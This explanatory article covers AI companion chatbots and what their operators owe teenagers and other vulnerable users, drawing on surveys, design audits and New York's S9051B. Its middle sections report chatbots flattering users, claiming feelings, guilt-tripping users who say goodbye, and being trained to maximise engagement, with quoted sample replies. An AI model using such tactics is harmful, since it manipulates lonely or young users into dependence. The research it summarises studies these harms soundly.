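# AI companions and their operators' duty to protect teenagers and other vulnerable users

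## What AI companions are and who uses them

An AI companion is a chatbot that gives human-like replies and keeps up a social or emotional relationship with its user over repeated conversations. People talk to companions as friends, romantic partners, confidants or characters in a shared story. The term covers both chatbots sold for this purpose and general-purpose chatbots that users come to treat this way. Since 2024, bereaved families have sued several companies that operate these chatbots, and legislators in the United States and elsewhere have begun to set rules on such companies' duties to teenagers and other vulnerable users.

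Companions reach people through three kinds of product. Dedicated apps such as Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Chai exist for the relationship itself. A Replika user names and dresses a single figure who is supposed to stay the same friend for years, while Character.AI and Chai offer large catalogues of characters, many made by other users. Social platforms have also added characters. Snapchat put a chatbot, My AI, into its users' chat lists in 2023, and Meta later let people build characters and talk to them on Instagram and Messenger. The third kind is general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which some people also use for company. Scientific American says they appeal to teenagers because they are always available, seem empathetic and sound confident.

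Assistants such as ChatGPT probably matter most for young people because so many already use them. ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* reports that 62% of US teenagers in higher-income households use ChatGPT. Character.AI is more popular in lower- and middle-income households than in higher-income ones, but only 14% of teenagers in those households use it.

### How a companion produces a reply

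Every current AI companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. After this initial training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, until its continuations read like replies.

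The model retains nothing between replies, so the app provides continuity by assembling a new document each time the user sends a message. The document begins with the persona, a written description of the character that includes a name, a history, a way of speaking, and perhaps an instruction to tease a little and never break character. The app then adds facts from persistent memory, a store of things the user mentioned in earlier conversations, such as a dog's name or an exam on Friday. After these, it adds as much of the current conversation as the model can process at once, followed by the new message. The model continues the document with what the character would plausibly write, and the app displays the result. The app may then save new facts for later use. An operator who rewrites the persona or swaps the model therefore changes the companion for every user at once.

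Much simpler software than this can make people feel understood. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords and applied a fixed rule to them. If a user typed that she was unhappy, the program might turn her words into a question, and if she mentioned her mother, it would reply with a request to hear more about her family. If no keyword matched, it replied with a stock phrase. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Researchers still call the tendency to attribute understanding to simple software the ELIZA effect.

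### Who the operator is

The operator of an AI companion is the company that offers it to the public. A different company often trains the model. In 2023, for example, Chai Research operated an app that ran on a modified version of GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to use. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and operates the service.

Most proposals place the main duties on the operator because it controls what the user encounters. It decides which personas to allow, what to store, whether to check ages and what to do when a conversation turns to suicide, and it is usually the only party able to read the conversation. The developer also has some influence, because the way it trains the model shapes how the model responds when the persona gives no guidance. On platforms with user-made characters, a user writes the persona, and that user may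 also be a teenager. The platform is still the operator because it runs the service.

### How many people use them

Estimates of how many young people use AI companions range from about one in twenty to nearly three in four, and much of that range comes from differences in what pollsters asked.

The most detailed recent figures for children are in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on media. In March 2026 the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 online, inviting them through parents on its survey panel. Of these children, 86% had used AI in some form. Among those users, 37% had used it at least once for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", including 29% of those aged 9 to 12, 39% of those aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Only 8% did so weekly and 5% daily. Across the whole sample, including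 children who never use AI, roughly 32% had done so at least once and about 4% did so daily.

These answers mostly describe general-purpose assistants. The definition of AI that the children saw listed ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and Copilot as examples of chatbots, but did not include any companion apps. A child who spends her evenings talking to a Character.AI character may not have thought of it when she answered.

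Common Sense Media ran another survey in 2026, of 1,211 US children in the same age range. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. About a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds and nearly half of teenagers used AI at least weekly. Because the survey combines chatbots with companions, the totals include children who only use ChatGPT to check their homework. The number of children with the means to form a relationship with an AI is therefore a good deal higher than the number who have formed one.

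Outside the United States, the broadest evidence comes from an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. These figures cover young adults as well as minors. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users must have had one too. Among respondents who had a relationship with an AI, almost half of Australians rated it as high in quality, compared with 12% of Poles, and in most countries a middling rating was the most common.

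Three further surveys of young Americans show how much the results depend on the question asked. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports a 2025 poll that asked specifically about companions. The researcher Jacqueline Nesi, cited in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, thinks the poll's totals may be slightly inflated, since some teenagers may have counted any chatbot despite the definition they saw. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports an autumn 2025 survey that asked about uses instead of products. Its sample was 1,458 teenagers and their parents, according to Courthouse News. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of 5,500 schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, which defined the category very broadly.

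| Survey | People | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Used one for social interaction or relationships, including role-play and conversation practice | About a third |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | US, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | US, 13–17 | Ever used one for emotional support or advice | 12% |
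| JED Foundation, in NPR, 2026 | US pupils, 9–17 | Use AI for schoolwork and also as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US, 9–17 | Would turn to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems | 5% |

The 72% and the 12% describe the same age group in the same country within the same year, but they measure different things. The 72% is the share who had ever tried a type of product for any reason, including curiosity, while the 12% is the share who had ever sought comfort or advice from a chatbot. The JED figure is high because it includes people who used AI while stressed, even if few people would say they have an AI companion. For example, it would cover a 15-year-old in Texas, interviewed by NPR, who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether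 his grade average would survive.

None of these surveys measures emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a companion for comfort or company that the user finds hard to cut back and that displaces other support. The March survey comes closest. The 5% who would go to a chatbot first compare with 56% who would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend. Among children who use AI, 11% agreed that it sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do, and 20% said they would find a month without AI hard, though that includes children who would miss it for their homework. On this evidence, heavy emotional reliance probably affects fewer than 10% of US children, but even 4% of Americans aged 9 to 17 would be well over a million children.

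Adults also use chatbots for emotional support. In February 2026, one in ten US adults said they did so, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among those under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, state of mind or circumstances make harm from a companion more likely or harder to escape. Teenagers are the largest such group and the one that most laws address, but some adults are vulnerable too. An isolated person may have nobody to contradict what the chatbot writes. A single bad reply could seriously harm someone who is suicidal. A chatbot may agree with a person's delusions where a friend would have expressed doubt, and a person with dementia or another cognitive impairment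 may forget that the chatbot is not human.

In principle, an operator needs to establish a user's age only once, because a birth date is fixed. Loneliness and suicidal thinking, by contrast, come and go, and an operator usually has no sign of them except what the user types.

Lonely and less happy children are also more likely to turn to a chatbot first with their feelings. In the March survey, 14% of children who often felt lonely would do so, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The share was 16% among children who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten, and 2% among the happiest. Common Sense Media cautions that a single survey cannot show whether loneliness leads to AI use or follows from it. Either way, an operator that designs for its average young user is designing for someone less lonely than the children most likely to confide in its product.

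The case for treating adolescents differently from adults rests on two findings in developmental psychology. Teenagers respond more strongly than adults to social rewards such as attention and approval, and their ability to stop, plan ahead and weigh later consequences keeps maturing into their twenties. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 people play a driving game, some alone and some with friends present. Players took more risks when friends were present, and the effect was stronger in those aged 13 to 22 than in adults of 24 and over. An AI companion offers attention at any hour, and ending the conversation takes self-control that teenagers are still developing. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* quotes a 2025 Common Sense Media report as saying that adolescents are also still acquiring critical thinking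 and emotional regulation. Tianjun Sun, a Rice University psychologist quoted by ConnectSafely, says chatbots were not designed to help with that growth.

Gardner and Steinberg studied human peers, so applying their findings to AI companions is an inference. The findings are also averages that don't change suddenly at 18, and many 16-year-olds have more self-control than many adults. They justify extra care for adolescents but don't establish the age at which it should stop.

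People disagree about how much care operators owe vulnerable users and who should enforce it. Some child-safety advocates want operators to withhold companion features from minors, usually meaning everyone under 18. Others would allow minors to use companions if operators owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A third group wants courts to make companies pay damages when a badly designed product injures someone. Opponents of broad mandates argue that age checks and compulsory safeguards reduce users' privacy, restrict free expression, cut some users off from support they value, and may do more harm than the companions. Some of these positions are compatible, and many of the people drafting bills favour both a statutory duty and the right to sue.

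## How design makes a chatbot seem human and keeps people talking

An AI companion seems human largely because of choices its operator makes. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of consultations with AI companies and child development specialists, treats these choices as ones a company can adjust.

Some design choices make the software seem like a person, such as giving it a lifelike voice. Researchers call this anthropomorphic design. Other choices get people to stay longer or come back sooner, such as rewarding them for opening the app every day. A product can have one kind without the other, as with a museum audio guide that sounds human or a puzzle game that gives daily rewards. In AI companions, seeming human also tends to keep people talking, because they find it harder to walk out on someone than to close a program. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three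 Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which time with a chatbot deepens emotional reliance, which leads to more time with it.

Most of the examples below come from two recent studies. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script in five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and noted every feature that seemed human or that steered the user to the company's advantage. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat logs. Chen and Hiniker sought out people with such relationships, so their interviews show what a feature can do to someone but not how often it does.

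### Features that make a chatbot seem human

The most direct human-like touch is a claim of feeling, such as "I missed you". The model produces that sentence as it produces any other, and no separate part of the program checks whether the model has the feeling. Rauh and colleagues noted 171 human-like touches across the five apps. In 61 of them, the app implied that the character had emotions, desires or other inner states. In 46, it presented the character as able to act in the physical world, such as by suggesting a walk or a coffee. Users can believe such claims. A 23-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study asked her companion whether it would look for her if it came into the real world. It replied that it would find her right away, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me".

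Relational wording, such as "I'm here for you", presents the conversation as a bond. An operator can write it into the persona, and training on people's ratings can also favour it. One student told her Replika that she was afraid of ending up alone. It replied that she would meet plenty of people and added "you have me". She told interviewers that from then on it seemed more like a person than a tool.

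A companion's persona gives it a past. Paradot, for example, gives its characters jobs and home cities. The model continues the story that the persona starts, so it also invents experiences to fit. A woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her companion a photo of the place, and it recommended a restaurant nearby. When she asked how it knew the restaurant, it said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew the business trip was made up, but she still felt less lonely.

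Voices and avatars add human cues beyond the text of the replies. Speech software reads the replies aloud, an animated face moves its mouth in time, and an image generator produces "photos" of the character. One man tried to give up the app Kindroid but went back because his companions could wave and move their faces as they talked. Replika shows its character in a furnished room and keeps a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away.

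A chatbot with persistent memory can store a user's mention of a Friday exam and send a message on Friday evening asking how it went. People tend to read this as care. One woman felt that her companion had "genuinely remembered" small details when it brought them up days or weeks later. Memory also makes it harder to switch apps, because a new companion would know nothing about the user.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, both makes a chatbot seem human and keeps people talking. Developers train models on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly, so the models learn to agree more. When the same woman admitted that she gave up easily, her companion called retreating "a very smart thing to do". After that, she trusted it more and asked for its judgment more often. Another participant turned to her companion after quarrels with her boyfriend because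 she could count on it to say he was wrong.

### Features that prolong use

The simplest way to keep a conversation going is to end every reply with a question. A 19-year-old told his AI companion that he felt down, and after it comforted him, he wrote that he felt better. The conversation could have stopped there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling further and offered to sweet-talk him for a while.

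Companion apps also send unprompted messages to users who have stopped chatting. At a set time or after a set event, the operator's server has the model write a message in character and sends it as a phone notification. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined nudged users to return regularly, and Linky and Paradot gave them in-app currency for switching notifications on. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants received messages asking where she was while she was visiting her boyfriend in another city. Another suspected that her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. Yet she also reasoned that the companion might feel alive only while she was talking to it, which made ignoring a notification seem like neglecting someone.

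Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. A streak is a harsher version of the same idea, in which the app counts consecutive days of use and resets the count to zero after one missed day.

Those three apps also give the relationship a level, as video games do for characters. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features, including more "intimacy" with the character. The apps also tie payment to the relationship. Paradot told a new user that the character was forming memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the user tried to read them. Replika shows the character's avatar behind its subscription page and has it react happily when the user buys it things, so declining to pay feels a little like disappointing a friend.

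The researchers disagreed about whether some items on this list were manipulation or ordinary marketing, particularly in-app adverts, level requirements and rewards for inviting friends. Their walk-throughs covered only early use, so they could not see what higher levels unlock.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot, which they would not do with a calculator. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer ones. Farewells were more likely in longer conversations. An operator can use a farewell to detect that a user is about to leave, and the researchers tested how companion apps respond to one.

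Researchers used a program built on GPT-4o to play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, the program exchanged four messages with a character, said it was leaving and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six categories of manipulation. The most common suggested that the user was leaving too soon (34% of the manipulative replies). Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user with questions (20%), hinted at something worth staying for (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%), or ignored the goodbye (3%). Some replies fitted more than one category.

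PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing, never replied manipulatively. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The effect size in the last column is Cohen's d, the difference from the neutral group divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

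| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent, on average | Further seconds spent | Effect size (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | – |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 1.31 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 0.61 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 1.46 | 55 | 0.67 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 0.53 |
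| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 0.43 |

De Freitas and colleagues put the largest increase at 14 times the neutral level, though the averages in the table would make it nearer 16. These ratios make the effect seem larger than it was, because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing more. The most effective hook led to three extra messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. That is trivial in a single conversation, but an app with millions of users can repeat it every night.

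Questionnaires linked the "one more thing" reply to curiosity, and linked the extra messages after every tactic partly to anger. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. In 75% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person clearly repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43% they gave the kind of polite replies people use to avoid offending a host. In a second experiment, with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

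In a third experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the farewells and rated the company behind it. Farewells in which the chatbot grabbed the user or pleaded made readers much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others. The "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective at keeping people talking, had no measurable effect on either. Customers will probably turn against a clingy chatbot, but market pressure gives an operator little reason to drop the "one more thing" reply. All participants in these experiments were paid adults talking to or reading about an unfamiliar chatbot. How teenagers respond to one they have known for months remains untested.

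### How training can favour engagement

A chatbot trained on whatever keeps people talking can start producing manipulative lines because they work, even if its operator never wrote any. The clearest public account of this kind of training comes from Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's attempt to make its chatbot more engaging without paying people to judge replies.

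The researchers started with a version of GPT-J trained further on novels, because training on ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. They then collected 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a chatbot reply, and labelled each of these replies by what the user did next. In the simplest scheme, a reply was labelled engaging (1) if the user wrote back and unengaging (0) if not. A stricter version required two more messages from the user. Another scheme labelled a reply 0 if the user pressed the button to generate a new one.

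Next they trained a second, much smaller model on these labels. This reward model reads the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimates the probability that the reply would earn a 1:

R(reply) = P(label = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

GPT-J itself did not change. Each time a user sent a message, it drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app displayed the one with the highest score. In an invented example, a user writes that it is getting late. "Sleep well" might score 0.30, two bits of small talk 0.50 and 0.55, and "Wait, I have a secret to tell you" 0.80, so the user sees only the reply about the secret. This can happen without anyone telling the chatbot to keep users up, because a kind goodbye tends to be the last message in a conversation, and every last message is labeled a failure.

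The company tested this on live users in a 30-day trial, comparing groups with and without a reward model. A model that predicted whether the user would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention, the share of new users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. One that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Predicting both raised retention by 30.3%, with a margin of about 4.5 points. These gains are relative, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that share to about 13%.

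Those figures come from a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, but they show that keeping people in a conversation and bringing them back the next month are different goals, which critics often merge. Avoiding replies that users disliked did more for the second. An operator could fairly call that making a better product. But no label recorded whether a user slept, felt better or saw a friend, so the system would have kept a harmful reply as readily as a helpful one, provided that people wrote back.

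The manipulative goodbyes can't yet be traced to this method. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues two years later, Chai's app had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, and the researchers could not tell whether such replies came from training, instructions in the persona or something else. The incentive to keep people talking extends beyond this method. Neugnot-Cerioli compares it to social media feeds, which use likes and watch time as signs of value. If chatbot companies do the same, they will tend to favor warm, agreeable replies because people return for them, whether or not those replies benefit users in the long run.

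### How general-purpose models behave

Teenagers mostly talk to general-purpose assistants, which have no built-in romance or levels, so researchers have begun to measure how human-like these assistants' behaviour is. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) sorted 14 human-like behaviours into four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building such as empathy or validation. A model playing the user held 960 five-round conversations with each of four assistants from 2024. Three models judged the replies, and one of them was also among the four being tested.

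All four assistants behaved similarly. They often validated the user and wrote "I", but seldom claimed to have a body or a childhood. Human-like behaviour was most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply, and one human-like behaviour made others more likely in the next reply. A safety test that checks only a model's first answer would miss much of this. The researchers then had 1,101 adults talk to a version of Gemini that was instructed to act either more or less like a human. The more human-like version scored 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other scored 3.25, so the behaviours that the models counted do affect how human a chatbot seems to people.

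Several newer tests measure whether a model resists or encourages a user's attachment. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) put 368 single prompts to four models and found that all four reinforced companionship more often than they kept a boundary. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used 800 conversations of up to 12 rounds, in which a model played one of four adults. Each conversation started with something ordinary, such as homework or feedback on a short story. In most conditions, the simulated user then treated the chatbot more and more as a person, a loved one or a substitute for other people. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment).

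Results depended more on the company than on the size of the model. Anthropic's two models averaged 0.14 and 0.26, OpenAI's 0.39 and 0.40, Google's 0.80 and 0.82, and xAI's 0.82 and 0.99. When a user had begun to hand over decisions, one Grok model replied, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." The main judge was itself an Anthropic model and might have favoured other Anthropic models. A judge from OpenAI produced almost the same ranking, but the worst model's score was 2.4 times the best model's instead of about seven times, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

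Singh and colleagues tested models that were free to consumers in April 2026, and companies have since released newer ones. They also left out under-18s, because a model ought to treat a child differently. The pattern is still useful for judging operators. If two models of different sizes from one company behave alike while rival companies' models differ widely, the most likely explanation is how each company trains its models, which companies can change.

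### A relational reply and a plain one

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how much a chatbot's wording alone matters to young people. They recruited 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Each person read, in random order, two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a project. The conversations were almost equal in length, and in both the chatbot encouraged the student to speak to the group. In one, the chatbot used a relational style, saying that it cared, was proud of the student and would always be there to listen. In the other, which the researchers call transparent, it said that AI has no feelings and described what "many students" experience.

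Of the adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Among parents choosing for their children, 53% preferred the relational chatbot, 29% preferred the transparent one and 18% liked both equally. Adolescents rated the relational chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness and the transparent one 2.83. They also found the relational chatbot more human, more likeable and somewhat more trustworthy.

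The adolescents who preferred the relational style had, on average, poorer family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. On an anxiety scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the two groups scored 51.3 and 44.9 respectively. Those who preferred the relational style also had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both equally. Depressive symptoms did not differ reliably. So the style that most increases closeness appeals most to adolescents with less support elsewhere. A stressed child may have good reason to want a kind reply, and these results do not show that the relational style does harm.

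The participants read conversations rather than taking part in them, and the two versions differed in several ways at once. The transparent chatbot disclaimed feelings, avoided "I", cited research and sounded rather stiff, and a reader might have disliked any of these. The features can be separated. Suppose, for example, that a 14-year-old writes at ten in the evening that her friends went to the cinema without her, talks about it for a while and then says she is going to bed.

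| Feature | Relational version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of feeling | "That breaks my heart." | "That sounds really hurtful." |
| Persona with a past | "My friends did the same to me at school." | Left out |
| Sycophancy | "They obviously don't deserve you." | "Maybe they left you out on purpose, or maybe they thought you were busy." |
| Persistent memory | "It's your birthday all over again. Only I remembered." | "You said Leila was kind to you last week. Could you ask her what happened?" |
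| Relational wording | "You'll always have me." | "Is there someone at home you could tell?" |
| Reply to a goodbye | "Already? I was about to tell you something." | "Good night, and good luck with Leila." |
| Unprompted message | "I've been awake thinking about you. Where are you?" | None |
| Paid intimacy | An offer to unlock a hug at the next level | None |

In the plain version, the chatbot is still kind. It acknowledges her hurt, uses what she said before to point her towards a friend, and lets her go to sleep. The chatbot in the relational version uses what she said to make her friends look worse.

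### What operators could remove

Defenders of companions reply that warmth is much of what makes a chatbot useful. People confide more readily in a chatbot that sounds kind, and a shy teenager may use it to rehearse a hard conversation that she would never start with a stern one. Kim's results partly support this. The adolescents rated the relational chatbot 4.29 out of 5 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment (p = 0.08), so Kim and colleagues describe the two as similarly helpful. But the raw gap was larger than the one for trust, which did reach significance. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so removing warmth might well make a chatbot less helpful.

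A chatbot can sound warm without giving good support. In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested 28 chatbots on simulated users who confided more only when a reply showed real understanding. In one illustration, a woman admits that she is terrified of getting married. The warmest-sounding reply calls her "sweetheart" and assures her that the couple will be happy, and she withdraws. She says more when a reply names her fear of losing control over her own life. Chatbots built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and the most common failure was warm language in place of real help. The results suggest that a chatbot needs skills other than warmth to be good company, including the ability to disagree gently. They cannot show that warmth is worthless, because the researchers chose not to score it.

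The features that prolong use would be the easiest to give up. In the farewell experiments, the "one more thing" reply kept people in the chat longer without making them expect to enjoy it more, so users would lose almost nothing if the app simply said goodbye. Much the same is probably true of daily rewards, levels that limit how affectionate the character is, and notifications in which the character says it misses the user. An app could still send reminders that users request. Flourish shows that a companion app can work without manipulative farewells, though it had less to gain from such farewells because it sold no premium add-ons at the time of the audit.

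Operators could also remove some human-like features without losing much. A chatbot can comfort a user without claiming to have been lonely, hungry or jealous, and it can take her side without agreeing that everyone else is wrong. Invented pasts are harder to judge, because a user who chooses to play out a story wants a character with a past. They are less necessary when she asks for advice about her own life.

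A chatbot's memory, voice and use of the word "I" have uses that are hard to replace. Memory means people don't have to explain a bereavement again every evening, and voice helps those who struggle to type. Ibrahim and colleagues regard first-person pronouns as fairly harmless but link expressions of attachment to a risk of dependence. An operator could keep all three features and let users see and delete what the app has stored.

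Relational wording such as "I'm here for you" is the hardest case. It is pleasant to read and easy to produce, but it is true only in the sense that the chatbot is available. Removing it would take away the style that the more anxious adolescents in Kim's study tended to prefer, and the study did not test whether they would then turn to a friend, another app or nobody.

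## The view that minors should not be offered companion features

The strictest view of operators' duties is that no company should offer a child software that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. People who hold this view accept that taking away a chatbot's relational wording might deprive an anxious teenager of some comfort. They include Common Sense Media, New York's attorney general Letitia James, parents whose children died after long use of chatbots, and the sponsors of a federal bill called the GUARD Act. New York has put much of this view into law through S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

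### The case against simulated relationships

Supporters of this view argue that the relationship itself harms minors, not just the occasional shocking reply. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet supporting the New York bill, describes chatbots that mirror a user's emotions, constantly validate them and are always available. Attachment therefore forms faster than with a person, and can displace real relationships. Human friends get tired, disagree and have other friends, and adolescents learn a lot from putting up with that. On this view, a companion would be bad for a 13-year-old even if it never wrote anything dangerous.

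Bereaved parents make the same argument from experience. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 after months of talking to Character.AI characters. In testimony quoted by K-12 Dive, she alleged that chatbots built to seem human had groomed him and kept him engaged by "supplanting the actual human relationships in his life". When Hochul signed the New York bill, she described a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had also died by suicide. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul said the boy had told a chatbot about intentions he never shared with his parents, and she alleged that it had encouraged him.

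Supporters also doubt that a minor can meaningfully consent to such a relationship. A 14-year-old may know when she signs up that a character is software without foreseeing how she will feel about it six months later. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, quoted in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, says that brain development and identity exploration make adolescents particularly vulnerable. The law often refuses to hold minors to bargains they are too young to judge, and S9051B voids any contract term that waives an operator's liability.

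Proponents also argue that filters fail in long conversations. After weeks of affectionate role-play, that role-play makes up most of the text the model is continuing, and safety training based on short examples may have less influence. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The users who most need a filter may get the least protection from it, because the people who are most attached are also likely to talk longest.

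Some sponsors add that companies have lost the right to ask for patience. Senator Richard Blumenthal said "I'm done with 'trust us'" at a committee meeting on the federal bill, according to his office's *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

The case against offering companion features to minors depends mostly on the claim that companions displace friends. If harmful replies were the only problem, better filters would be enough, and developers may improve them. The survey evidence on displacement is mixed so far. Most companion users in the 16-country Gallup survey had a strong in-person friendship, which suggests that companions rarely replace friends entirely but doesn't show whether users saw their friends less.

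### What New York prohibits

S9051B covers far more than dedicated companion apps. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that people write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition doesn't mention friendship or emotion, so it covers ChatGPT and Gemini as clearly as Replika. Supporters wanted this breadth. Common Sense Media argues that a student who starts with homework and moves on to personal matters is more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend.

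An operator may still offer a chatbot to minors if it has none of twelve "unsafe" features. The operator must keep these features off for all users, including adults, until it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. The prohibition applies throughout an interaction.

| The chatbot may not | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | A pirate who is afraid of the sea |
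| State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | "As your coach, I expect better." |
| Present something as its personal opinion, or make an emotional appeal | "My favourite is the second poem." |
| Flatter the user or agree sycophantically | "You're cleverer than your whole class." |
| Ask about or discuss the user's emotions unprompted, beyond directly answering a message | "Are you lonely tonight?" |
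| Use health, wellbeing or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | "Is your headache from yesterday better?" |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | "There's somebody in here." |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general adds by regulation | Depends on the regulations |
| Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive drug or alcohol use | – |
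| Encourage secrecy about the chats, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults | "Let's keep this between us." |
| Put engagement ahead of its own safety safeguards | Continuing a role-play that a safeguard should have stopped |
| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | – |

The first eight items concern the simulated relationship or deception about it, and only the last four resemble the harmful-content rules people usually expect from a child-safety law.

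The exemptions are narrow. One covers customer service bots and another covers tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but both apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. The third covers systems a business uses internally. Schools and video games have no exemption of their own.

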